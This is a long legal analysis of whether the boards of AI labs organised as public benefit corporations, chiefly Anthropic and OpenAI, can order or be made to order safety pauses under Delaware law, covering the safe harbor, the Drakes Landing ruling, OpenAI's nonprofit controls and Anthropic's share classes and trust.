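The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can pause for humanity's sake and record that reason in the minutes. If the board of a conventional corporation, such as Meta or Alphabet, knowingly gave up $3 billion of its stockholders' money to protect other people, minutes giving that reason would document the board's bad faith. PBC law requires directors to take those other people into account, but it doesn't fix how much weight anyone's interests should get, so it protects a board that refuses to pause about as well as one that pauses.

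### What the board has to balance

Delaware has allowed companies to become public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. Under section 361 of the Delaware Code's corporation chapter, ordinary corporate law applies to PBCs except where the PBC provisions add to or differ from it. A PBC's directors therefore keep the protection of the business judgment rule, the demand requirement and any exculpation clause in the charter.

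Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. A benefit can be a positive effect on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders, or a "reduction of negative effects" on them. The second kind matters for a pause because often its only benefit is a lower chance of harm.

Anthropic's stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The words "responsible" and "long-term" would help directors defend a delay. They would help less in defending an exit from AI development, since a stockholder could argue that a company can't develop AI responsibly if it has stopped developing it.

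Section 365(a) requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The last two can conflict. Suppose criminals are using a lab's model to break into computer systems, and the lab withdraws it. The public becomes safer, but hospitals that use the model are materially affected because they lose a service. The statute doesn't rank these interests, so the directors have to. On safety questions, however, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission.

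### Protection for directors

Under section 365(b), the PBC provisions create no duty from directors to the people who are supposed to benefit. If a lab releases a model that damages someone's business, the owner can't sue the directors for failing to weigh the owner's interests properly, but may have a claim against the company under another law.

The rest of section 365(b) is the PBC safe harbor, which treats directors as having satisfied their fiduciary duties if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last requirement is a very low bar, because a decision can meet it even if most sensible people would disagree, as long as one would approve.

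Section 365(c) also protects directors if the safe harbor fails. If directors without a conflict of interest get the balance wrong, this doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of an exculpation clause, unless the charter provides otherwise. The same rule applies to indemnification, under which a company covers its directors' legal costs and liabilities. An exculpation clause should therefore protect such directors from paying damages for giving humanity too much weight.

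The safe harbor refers only to directors. A chief executive who stops a training run without asking the board may therefore have to rely on the ordinary business judgment rule, even if they also sit on the board. A board could reduce this risk by approving the company's pause procedures in advance.

### The first court decision

PBCs are no longer rare. The law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs whose shares trade publicly or soon will. But no Delaware court had ruled on PBC directors' duties until 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*.

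The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends money to international students. MPower's loan agreements required it to hold a minimum amount of cash on 31 January 2025, and it was running short. After it failed to raise capital, two of its lenders, the investment firms Tilden Park and King Street, offered $15 million. They already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and about 25.5% of its common stock. One day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their debt into stock, as Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) recounts.

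The conversion price was $2.25 a share, far below the $15.50 in MPower's last funding round four years earlier, according to the law firm Reed Smith. If the lenders converted all their debt, they would own nearly 85% of the company, and the other stockholders' share would fall from 74.5% to about 15%.

Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's nine directors, and both stayed out of the vote. The board set up a committee of three independent directors, which hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and looked for better offers. Stockholders with more than half of the stock demanded a vote on the deal, but the committee approved it without one. MPower arranged to borrow roughly $28 million and gave the two lenders the right to appoint most of its board. Holders of about 30% of the stock sued the committee's members. They also sued the lenders for aiding and abetting, accusing them of knowingly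 helping the directors breach their duties.

In an ordinary corporation, a change of control like this triggers the *Revlon* duty to get stockholders the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because they can't both balance three interests and maximize one of them. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis explained that Musk had offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. A PBC's directors could have taken that concern into account.

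Under *Revlon*, the judge also examines the directors' work more strictly, asking whether they acted reasonably instead of presuming that they acted properly. Cook suggested that a modified version, which he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", might apply when a PBC changes hands. The judge would then ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside a range of reasonable choices. Cook didn't decide whether this test applied, because the plaintiffs hadn't overcome the safe harbor.

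The plaintiffs had to allege facts suggesting that the committee didn't meet the safe harbor's conditions. They had already conceded that they couldn't show gross negligence and that the committee's members were disinterested. Cook reasoned that even under the stricter test, they would have had to show that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Their complaint was only about the search for a better price and, as Morrison Foerster (2026) pointed out, used the words "public benefit" just once, to describe what kind of company MPower was.

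Cook treated the remaining question, whether the directors had used sound judgment, as a test for waste, which means a deal so one-sided that the company gets essentially nothing in return. MPower had received money it urgently needed, and the plaintiffs didn't argue that the deal was wasteful, so Cook dismissed the claim against the directors. The claim that the lenders had aided a breach failed too, because the directors hadn't committed one.

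### How much of this applies to a pause

The ruling on price has little relevance to a pause, because a lab that pauses isn't selling itself. The ruling on the safe harbor matters much more, because Section 365(b) covers any decision that involves the balancing requirement, and a safety pause involves it more obviously than MPower's loan did. A stockholder who complains only that a pause lost money would repeat the MPower plaintiffs' mistake.

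The dismissal of the claim against the lenders could also help people who are not directors. For example, a stockholder might accuse a safety organization of pressing a lab's directors into an unlawful pause. If the safe harbor protected the directors, there would be no breach for the organization to have aided.

PBC enhanced scrutiny probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary pause, even if a later court adopts it for sales. Courts use enhanced scrutiny mainly when directors sell control of a company or defend themselves against a bidder or a dissident stockholder. A board might face it if it announced a pause during a takeover fight to make the company less attractive.

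Still, *Drakes Landing* is one trial judge's decision, and the Delaware Supreme Court could read the statute differently. The plaintiffs also made Cook's decision easier by conceding so much, and the next plaintiffs will know that they have to attack the balancing itself. A pause would also be harder to defend than what MPower's directors did. They were trying to keep the company from breaching its loan agreements, whereas a lab's directors would be choosing to lose money.

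The whole ruling would apply in one situation, where a long pause had used up a lab's cash and its board had to accept a rescue like MPower's. Under *Drakes Landing*, the directors could choose a lender that would keep the safety measures in place over one that offered a better price but wanted the lab to restart at once. They could also choose the second lender, as long as they had considered all three interests.

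### Would a pause meet the safe harbor's conditions?

Consider again a six-month training pause that costs a company $3 billion. A PBC's minutes might read:

> The finance chief estimates that the pause will cost $3 billion and leave enough cash for two years. The safety team estimates a 5% chance of serious harm to other organizations if training continues under the current controls, and a 1% chance after the planned repairs. Customers will keep the current models but wait longer for the next one. The board has weighed these effects and the public benefit in the charter, and it approves the pause although stockholders will probably lose money.

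Including the last clause would be reckless in an ordinary corporation's minutes, but it is useful in a public benefit corporation's because it shows that the directors considered stockholders' interests before deciding against them.

#### Informed

Under the business judgment rule, directors fail this condition only if they are grossly negligent. MPower's directors are a good model because they took independent advice and looked for alternatives even though the company was short of time. A lab's board could likewise consider whether a shorter pause or tighter controls would achieve the same thing.

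A board worried about safety is most likely to overlook the financial cost of a pause. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that before approving any launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The analysis would cover which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to its cash and its staff's pay. Directors who had done this could show that they were informed even if they later had to decide on a pause within hours.

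It isn't clear whether directors must consider all three interests to use the safe harbor. Morrison Foerster observed that Cook's reasoning might protect a director who had considered only one, because a plaintiff has to show a failure on all three. But the firm advised boards to consider and document each one. That seems wise, because section 365(a) requires directors to balance all three, and a court might not read the ruling as protecting a board that had openly ignored stockholders.

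#### Disinterested

Directors of AI labs often own a lot of the company's stock. Under section 365(c), this doesn't create a conflict of interest by itself unless it would also create one in an ordinary corporation. Owning stock usually helps directors defend a decision to pause, because they lose money along with the other stockholders. Mark Zuckerberg's stake would help him in the same way at Meta.

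A large enough stake in a rival can still disqualify a director, as in an ordinary corporation. A few thousand dollars in a fund that owns the rival's shares is unlikely to sway anyone, but a director who founded the rival or works for it should stay out of the decision.

A director's ties to customers are harder to judge, because a customer can gain or lose from a pause. An executive at a software company that builds on the lab's models may want the next model as soon as possible. Another may welcome a delay if it frees computing capacity for the model their company already uses. The board would need to ask how the pause would affect that customer, and whether the director's job or pay depends on that effect.

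Directors may also have strong views about AI safety. A plaintiff might call these views bias, but they aren't a financial interest, and they match the purpose in Anthropic's charter.

The safe harbor refers to each director's own decision, so one conflicted director shouldn't deprive the others of protection. But a plaintiff could argue that the conflicted director influenced the others. The MPower plaintiffs alleged this about Tilden Park's two directors, even though both had stayed out of the vote. In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Greco and Guarnera (2026) recommended that boards check at the outset whether they have enough disinterested directors, and form a committee if they don't.

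#### Not waste

Sidley reported that the court described the waste standard as "extreme and rarely satisfied". A temporary pause should easily survive a waste claim if the lab uses the time to fix something. The lab gives up income in exchange for safer systems, and it can still sell its existing models.

A pause that brings the company itself no benefit could still expose a PBC's directors to a claim of waste. The humanity minutes from the ordinary corporation recorded that the pause would bring it "no offsetting benefit", and a plaintiff could quote the same line against a PBC's directors. The directors would answer that protecting the public is part of what a PBC exists to do, so money spent on it isn't wasted. This is probably right, since otherwise the safe harbor would fail in the cases where directors most need it. But *Drakes Landing* didn't test the point, because MPower got its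 cash. A careful board would also record any real benefits to the company.

The defense weakens as a pause gets longer and less useful. Suppose a lab stops all training indefinitely with no plan for making its models safer, and keeps paying for idle machines while a competitor sells an equally dangerous model. Its directors could still hope to set an example or persuade governments to act. A court might well accept that reason, but this is the kind of pause a plaintiff would want to challenge.

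### Who can sue

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if together they own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

The difference is very large for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its November 2026 IPO, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares, worth about $1.5 trillion at the $83 offering price.

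| Anthropic's share price, 19 November 2026 | Value of the company | Value of 2% | Shares needed to reach $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offering price) | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | About 24,100 |
| $111.50 (opening price) | $2.01 trillion | $40 billion | About 17,900 |
| $97.17 (closing price) | $1.75 trillion | $35 billion | About 20,600 |

*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a lower value at almost the same closing price, so the two reports must have used different share counts. At that value, 2% would be worth $26 billion. The $2 million alternative doesn't depend on the share count, and at $83 a share it is 15,000 times smaller than the 2% stake.

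Almost any investment fund that owns Anthropic stock could meet this threshold, as could many early employees. Smaller investors can combine their holdings. The requirement would stop someone with a hundred shares from suing alone, but it wouldn't protect Anthropic from a determined law firm. SpaceX's 3% rule, by comparison, requires a stake worth tens of billions of dollars.

The law values the shares on the day the plaintiffs sue. If a pause halved Anthropic's share price from $83 to $41.50, the plaintiffs would need about 48,200 shares. They would also have to satisfy the usual rules for derivative suits.

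OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded when Anthropic listed, so a plaintiff would need 2% of OpenAI's stock to sue. That is $2 billion of stock for every $100 billion OpenAI is worth, so only its largest investors could sue alone. If OpenAI lists its shares on a national exchange, the threshold will drop to $2 million at most.

Some plaintiffs may try to avoid section 367 and its minimum stake. The section covers suits "to enforce the balancing requirement", so a stockholder might instead allege ordinary disloyalty, such as a director taking money from a rival to support the pause. A court could decide that no minimum stake applies to that claim.

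### Permission without an obligation

Critics object that a PBC's directors can pause but never have to. In theory, a stockholder with $2 million of Anthropic shares could sue the board for releasing a dangerous model without considering the public. But the directors would have the same safe harbor as a board that paused. If they had read the safety reports, had no conflicts of interest and decided that the benefits of the release outweighed the risks, the suit would almost certainly fail. The people most at risk couldn't bring such a suit unless they owned enough stock.

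The company also has a lot of control over how its record is judged. Section 366 requires a PBC to send stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include facts as well as the board's own assessment, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. Experts interviewed by ABC News thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide whether it was benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the "real test" would come when the public benefit became costly.

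Anthropic's own prospectus gives critics some support. Mowshowitz concluded from it that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own, because most of its proposals for pacing AI development depended on the whole industry taking part. The PBC statute doesn't prevent a board from taking that position.

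Defenders of the statute reply that it was meant to give directors discretion. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, wrote in 2014 that the business judgment rule would protect a board's good-faith balancing and that section 365 made this explicit. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, who are lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, took a similar view in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. They wrote that PBC directors' duties were intended to have a different purpose, and they welcomed the flexibility the safe harbor gives boards. Their firm is named on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement, so they aren't neutral, but the wording of the statute supports them.

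There is also a practical argument for discretion. If the law let any member of the public sue a lab for balancing competing interests badly, the lab could be sued both for releasing a model and for withholding it from patients who might have benefited. Judges would then have to decide which models were safe enough, and they have no particular expertise in that.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) law gives directors wide discretion, so it doesn't guarantee that a lab will pause. Directors have a duty to balance stockholders' interests with those of the public. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that they "can and must" do so, and warned that choosing the PBC form was "not a free pass". But a court is likely to enforce that duty only against directors who were careless, had a conflict of interest or acted wildly unreasonably. Under the statute, directors who decide against a pause can't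 claim that their duty to stockholders left them no choice.

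## Can OpenAI's nonprofit stop the company?

The OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of a model through its Safety and Security Committee. It can probably stop a training run too, although that power isn't explicit in the published documents. OpenAI's corporate charter forbids the company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions, which gives a cautious board more protection than the usual rules for public benefit corporations. It is less clear whether the Foundation would use its powers against the company's management, since nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

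### What the nonprofit kept

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit business to raise money and capped investors' profits. The nonprofit's board governed that business and had a duty only to the mission, so it could have stopped the business without considering what investors would lose.

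In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. By May 2025 OpenAI was assuring California's attorney general that the nonprofit would continue to control the business (OpenAI, 2025). The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. It removed the profit cap and left the nonprofit with 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign by legal and AI policy groups that opposed the original plan.

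The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains the main safeguards. The Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, and can also remove them. On "safety and security issues", those directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

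Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured the same three commitments before issuing a statement of no objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security".

### Which pauses the committee can order

The memorandum explicitly mentions only pauses on releases. To pause training, the SSC would have to rely on a separate contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions "relating to safety and security". Its oversight covers model development as well as deployment, so it could presumably refuse to approve a dangerous training run. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract, which may require approval only at certain points, such as before a launch.

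The SSC could probably require OpenAI to take a model offline until its safeguards work. An exit from frontier AI is much harder to describe as a safeguard, so the Foundation would probably have to appoint company directors who were willing to stop. It could also block a sale of the company's material assets, which requires the Foundation's written approval.

An order from the SSC would help the company's directors in court, because a stockholder would find it hard to blame them for obeying a committee that the company had agreed by contract to obey.

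### Could a stockholder still sue?

OpenAI's directors, unlike Meta's, take the greater legal risk when they put stockholders first. A director who voted to keep training a dangerous model because a delay would hurt the share price would violate the company's charter.

Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract between a company and its stockholders, so anyone who buys OpenAI shares accepts the mission-only duty with them. If a stockholder complained that a six-month safety pause had cost $3 billion, the directors could answer that the charter forbade them to weigh that loss. This defense looks strong, but no Delaware court appears to have tested it, and it wouldn't block claims that the directors had ignored the evidence about the danger or had invented a safety problem to help a rival in which they owned shares.

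A plaintiff could also argue that the clause is invalid. The memorandum bases the clause on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter change how the board manages the company. But section 365(a), which requires directors to balance three interests, takes precedence over the general corporation law. Section 365(a) doesn't mention exceptions in the charter, whereas section 365(c) expressly allows one, so a court could infer that the legislature meant to make balancing compulsory.

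OpenAI could reply that section 365(a) doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets, and that its directors still balance all three across the business as a whole, with the charter setting in advance which one takes priority on safety. Either reading is plausible. If a court struck the clause down, the directors could rely on the PBC safe harbor, which should protect most pauses. But if the board had obeyed the clause, its minutes might never mention stockholders, and a plaintiff could use them to argue that the directors hadn't balanced the interests at all.

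The directors could reduce this risk by considering the company's finances for the sake of the mission. OpenAI can't do much for humanity if it is bankrupt, so its board can reasonably ask whether the company could pay its computing bills during a pause. A director who sincerely believes that a less careful rival will otherwise build AGI first could also conclude that OpenAI should keep training to serve the mission.

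In February, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. Some critics think the mission has become less cautious, but the new wording probably doesn't change the directors' duty, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, not the summary on the tax form.

### What counts as a safety issue

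The mission-only duty applies to "safety and security issues", a phrase the memorandum doesn't fully define. The phrase does include everything the SSC's members do in that role, so the duty should automatically apply to a halt ordered by the committee. It should also apply if the company's board holds back a model because the model can break into computer systems.

A pause to give workers time to adjust to automation is harder to classify. It might serve the mission, but a stockholder could call it an economic decision, subject to the ordinary balancing requirement. Signing a long computing contract raises a different problem, because the board could treat it as purely commercial even though the bills might later make a pause unaffordable.

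In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) urged OpenAI to publish the contract language that sets the limits of the SSC's approval right. Until OpenAI does, outsiders can't tell which decisions the committee is entitled to review.

### Two requests for delay

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations, and chief executive Sam Altman was one of its first members, according to OpenAI (2024). The committee's current authority dates from a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI hasn't published. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the for-profit company's board but may attend its meetings.

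Kolter testified in federal court on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". It had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter also testified that there had been no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain, which quoted the trial transcript.

The committee's two requests are the best available evidence that it can slow the company down. But the public doesn't know when or why the committee made them, and a request that management accepts doesn't show what would happen if management refused. A company might also accept a short delay but resist a long one.

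The SSC's role in OpenAI's training pauses of 2026 is unclear. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, but hasn't disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier security failures. On 27 June, more than three weeks before OpenAI announced the hack, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. If nobody told the SSC, it couldn't have used its power to intervene.

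### Can the nonprofit act independently?

The Foundation can replace the company's directors, but this power is hard to use because most of them also sit on the Foundation's board. If the nine directors who serve on both boards voted to continue a dangerous project, the Foundation could remove them only if several of the nine voted for their own removal.

The memorandum required OpenAI to have a second nonprofit-only director, besides Kolter, within a year. The OpenAI Foundation met this requirement in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. Christiano also joined the SSC and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment written by critics of the company a year after the restructuring, called the appointment "the bare minimum".

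The same critics reported that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which had signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. A long pause could hurt Cerebras, so a plaintiff who thought OpenAI should have paused might question whether those directors were disinterested.

The Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth too. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in its 2025 statement that this interest could bias the SSC towards speed. But the Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission, so they can't lawfully approve a dangerous model just to increase the stake's value.

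A lack of staff may be a more immediate problem. The SSC consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". It makes sense for the company to do the testing, because its engineers know the models best, but a committee that gets all its information from those engineers and their managers will struggle to overrule them.

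The Foundation could get staff and other resources from the company. The memorandum obliges the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Even a determined board might fail to stop the company. In Fortune, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that no corporate form can protect OpenAI's mission by itself, citing the nonprofit board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. OpenAI maintains that the Foundation controls the business and keeps the mission at its center. The delays Kolter described give that claim some support, but the Foundation has not publicly overruled a determined management since the restructuring.

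### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles separate from the company's corporate charter, could give OpenAI a way out of the race to build AGI. It promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The OpenAI Charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

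The memorandum requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter and describes the Charter as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions". But the promise doesn't appear in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement argued that it must appear there to be legally binding on the company.

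The wording would be hard to enforce in any case. OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to AGI, and a court would be reluctant to make those judgments for it. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but the company had said little about how it would carry it out. Directors who wanted to stop competing could cite the promise in their defense, but it would be much less useful to someone trying to force them to stop.

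### If OpenAI lists its shares

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). A listing wouldn't automatically end the Foundation's control, which lasts as long as the Foundation holds special shares called Class N. The company generally can't create other shares that vote in director elections without the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to any material reduction in its Class N rights.

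Stockholders other than the Foundation have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement explains that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove directors. But without the Foundation, the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, about 83% of the other shares would be enough.

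The Foundation would then appoint the replacements. Investors could therefore punish directors for a pause, but they couldn't install new ones who had promised to end it. A listing would also make it easier for investors to sue, because it would lower the minimum stake needed to enforce the balancing requirement.

### Who can enforce the mission?

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, went to court to enforce the nonprofit's mission himself. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning that mission and profiting from the change. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a unanimous nine-member jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as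 untimely" (Fortune, 2026).

Musk had three years to sue. The Daily Journal reported that Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to end the case over this deadline because, by Musk's account of events, he had met it. The jury disagreed and found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

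The outcome therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI's structure is lawful, or that a donor could never win such a case. A claim about a more recent decision, such as the release of a dangerous model in 2026, wouldn't have the same timing problem. But the donor would still have to show a right to sue, which charity law mostly reserves to attorneys general.

Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general can also take disputes over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the attorneys general could intervene if the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. They would have much less reason to challenge a genuine safety pause, because their main task is to protect the mission.

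The attorneys general need information to do this well. Foundation directors must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It hadn't published one by early September 2026, though Not For Private Gain expected the first soon. It is unclear whether the company has published one since. In an Economic Security Project press release, a coalition of critics called on California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine whether the Foundation was independent enough and was keeping its commitments.

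California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. It accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of other incidents. OpenAI responded that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major lab had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with his office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, and such an order could limit its training even if the Foundation never acts.

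## Who could order or overrule a pause at Anthropic?

Anthropic's board can order a pause, and the company's public stockholders don't have enough votes to end one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, but unlike the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, it can't itself halt a model. The founders control most other stockholder votes. They can't outvote the trust's directors, but they may be able to end the trust's control with employees' help.

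### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters put to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
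| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (the "Founder LLC"), which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT, which holds the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few limited matters | No |

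Zinner found the same division of votes in the final prospectus. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the share sale and Google owned 13.4%, but neither can vote those Class N shares in director elections. The seven companies that bought stock privately alongside the public offering, including Nvidia and Microsoft, also received Class N shares. Several of Anthropic's suppliers could lose a great deal from a long pause, but they would have to apply any pressure through their contracts.

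The founders vote their Class F share as a group. Any four of the seven can decide how it votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the share. The share disappears if the LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days, which may not happen for a long time. The founders can also name successors in a confidential, ranked list (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

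Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. If all seven voted those shares the same way as the Class F share, they would have roughly 57% of the general vote.

### What the trust can do

Anthropic created the trust because PBC law lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to the public. The trustees can replace directors they think give too little weight to the company's mission.

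In October, Lichtenberg listed four trustees and one vacancy among the trust's five positions. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

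The trustees can't order a pause. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors who share their concerns, but those directors must decide for themselves.

It is also unclear which decisions reach the directors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The board can overrule management, but only if it knows about the decision in time.

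The trust's majority may also be weaker than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. A vote could therefore end three to three, and the charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie. Zinner noted that one of the trust's seats requires additional approval, so the trust may not be able to fill every vacancy by itself.

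### Who can end the trust's control

Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described this power as a "failsafe" for stockholders. The required supermajority would grow over time, because the commitment to the trust would matter more as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

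The charter was stricter, requiring both the trust's own consent and other stockholders' approval to convert the trust's special stock into ordinary stock. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the charter, quoted two ways to get the stockholders' approval. One required votes from several groups, including 75% of most of the voting preferred stock. The other required 85% of all stock with a general vote, excluding the trust's. loops found nothing in the charter that let stockholders override the trust, and inferred that this power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

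The listing moved much of the investors' power to the founders. Razavi's seat had belonged to the preferred stockholders, but the general vote now fills it, and the Founder LLC controls that vote. Outside investors can't win a general vote unless the founders support them or fail to agree among themselves.

The employees could be decisive if, as Mowshowitz concluded, they and the founders can together overrule the trust. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employee stock would break ties on some corporate issues. Without a special procedure for overruling the trust, the founders would struggle to remove its powers, because an ordinary charter amendment in Delaware starts with a board resolution, which the trust's directors could vote down.

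### The board pauses and the founders object

Suppose the trust has filled all four of its board seats, and those four directors vote for a six-month training pause. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the third director elected by the general vote oppose it. The pause passes four to three.

The founders can use their 50.1% to replace the three directors who already agree with them, but under Delaware law only the trust can remove its own directors without cause, and an honest disagreement about safety isn't cause. The board wins unless the founders persuade the trustees to elect different directors or persuade the employees to help end the trust's control.

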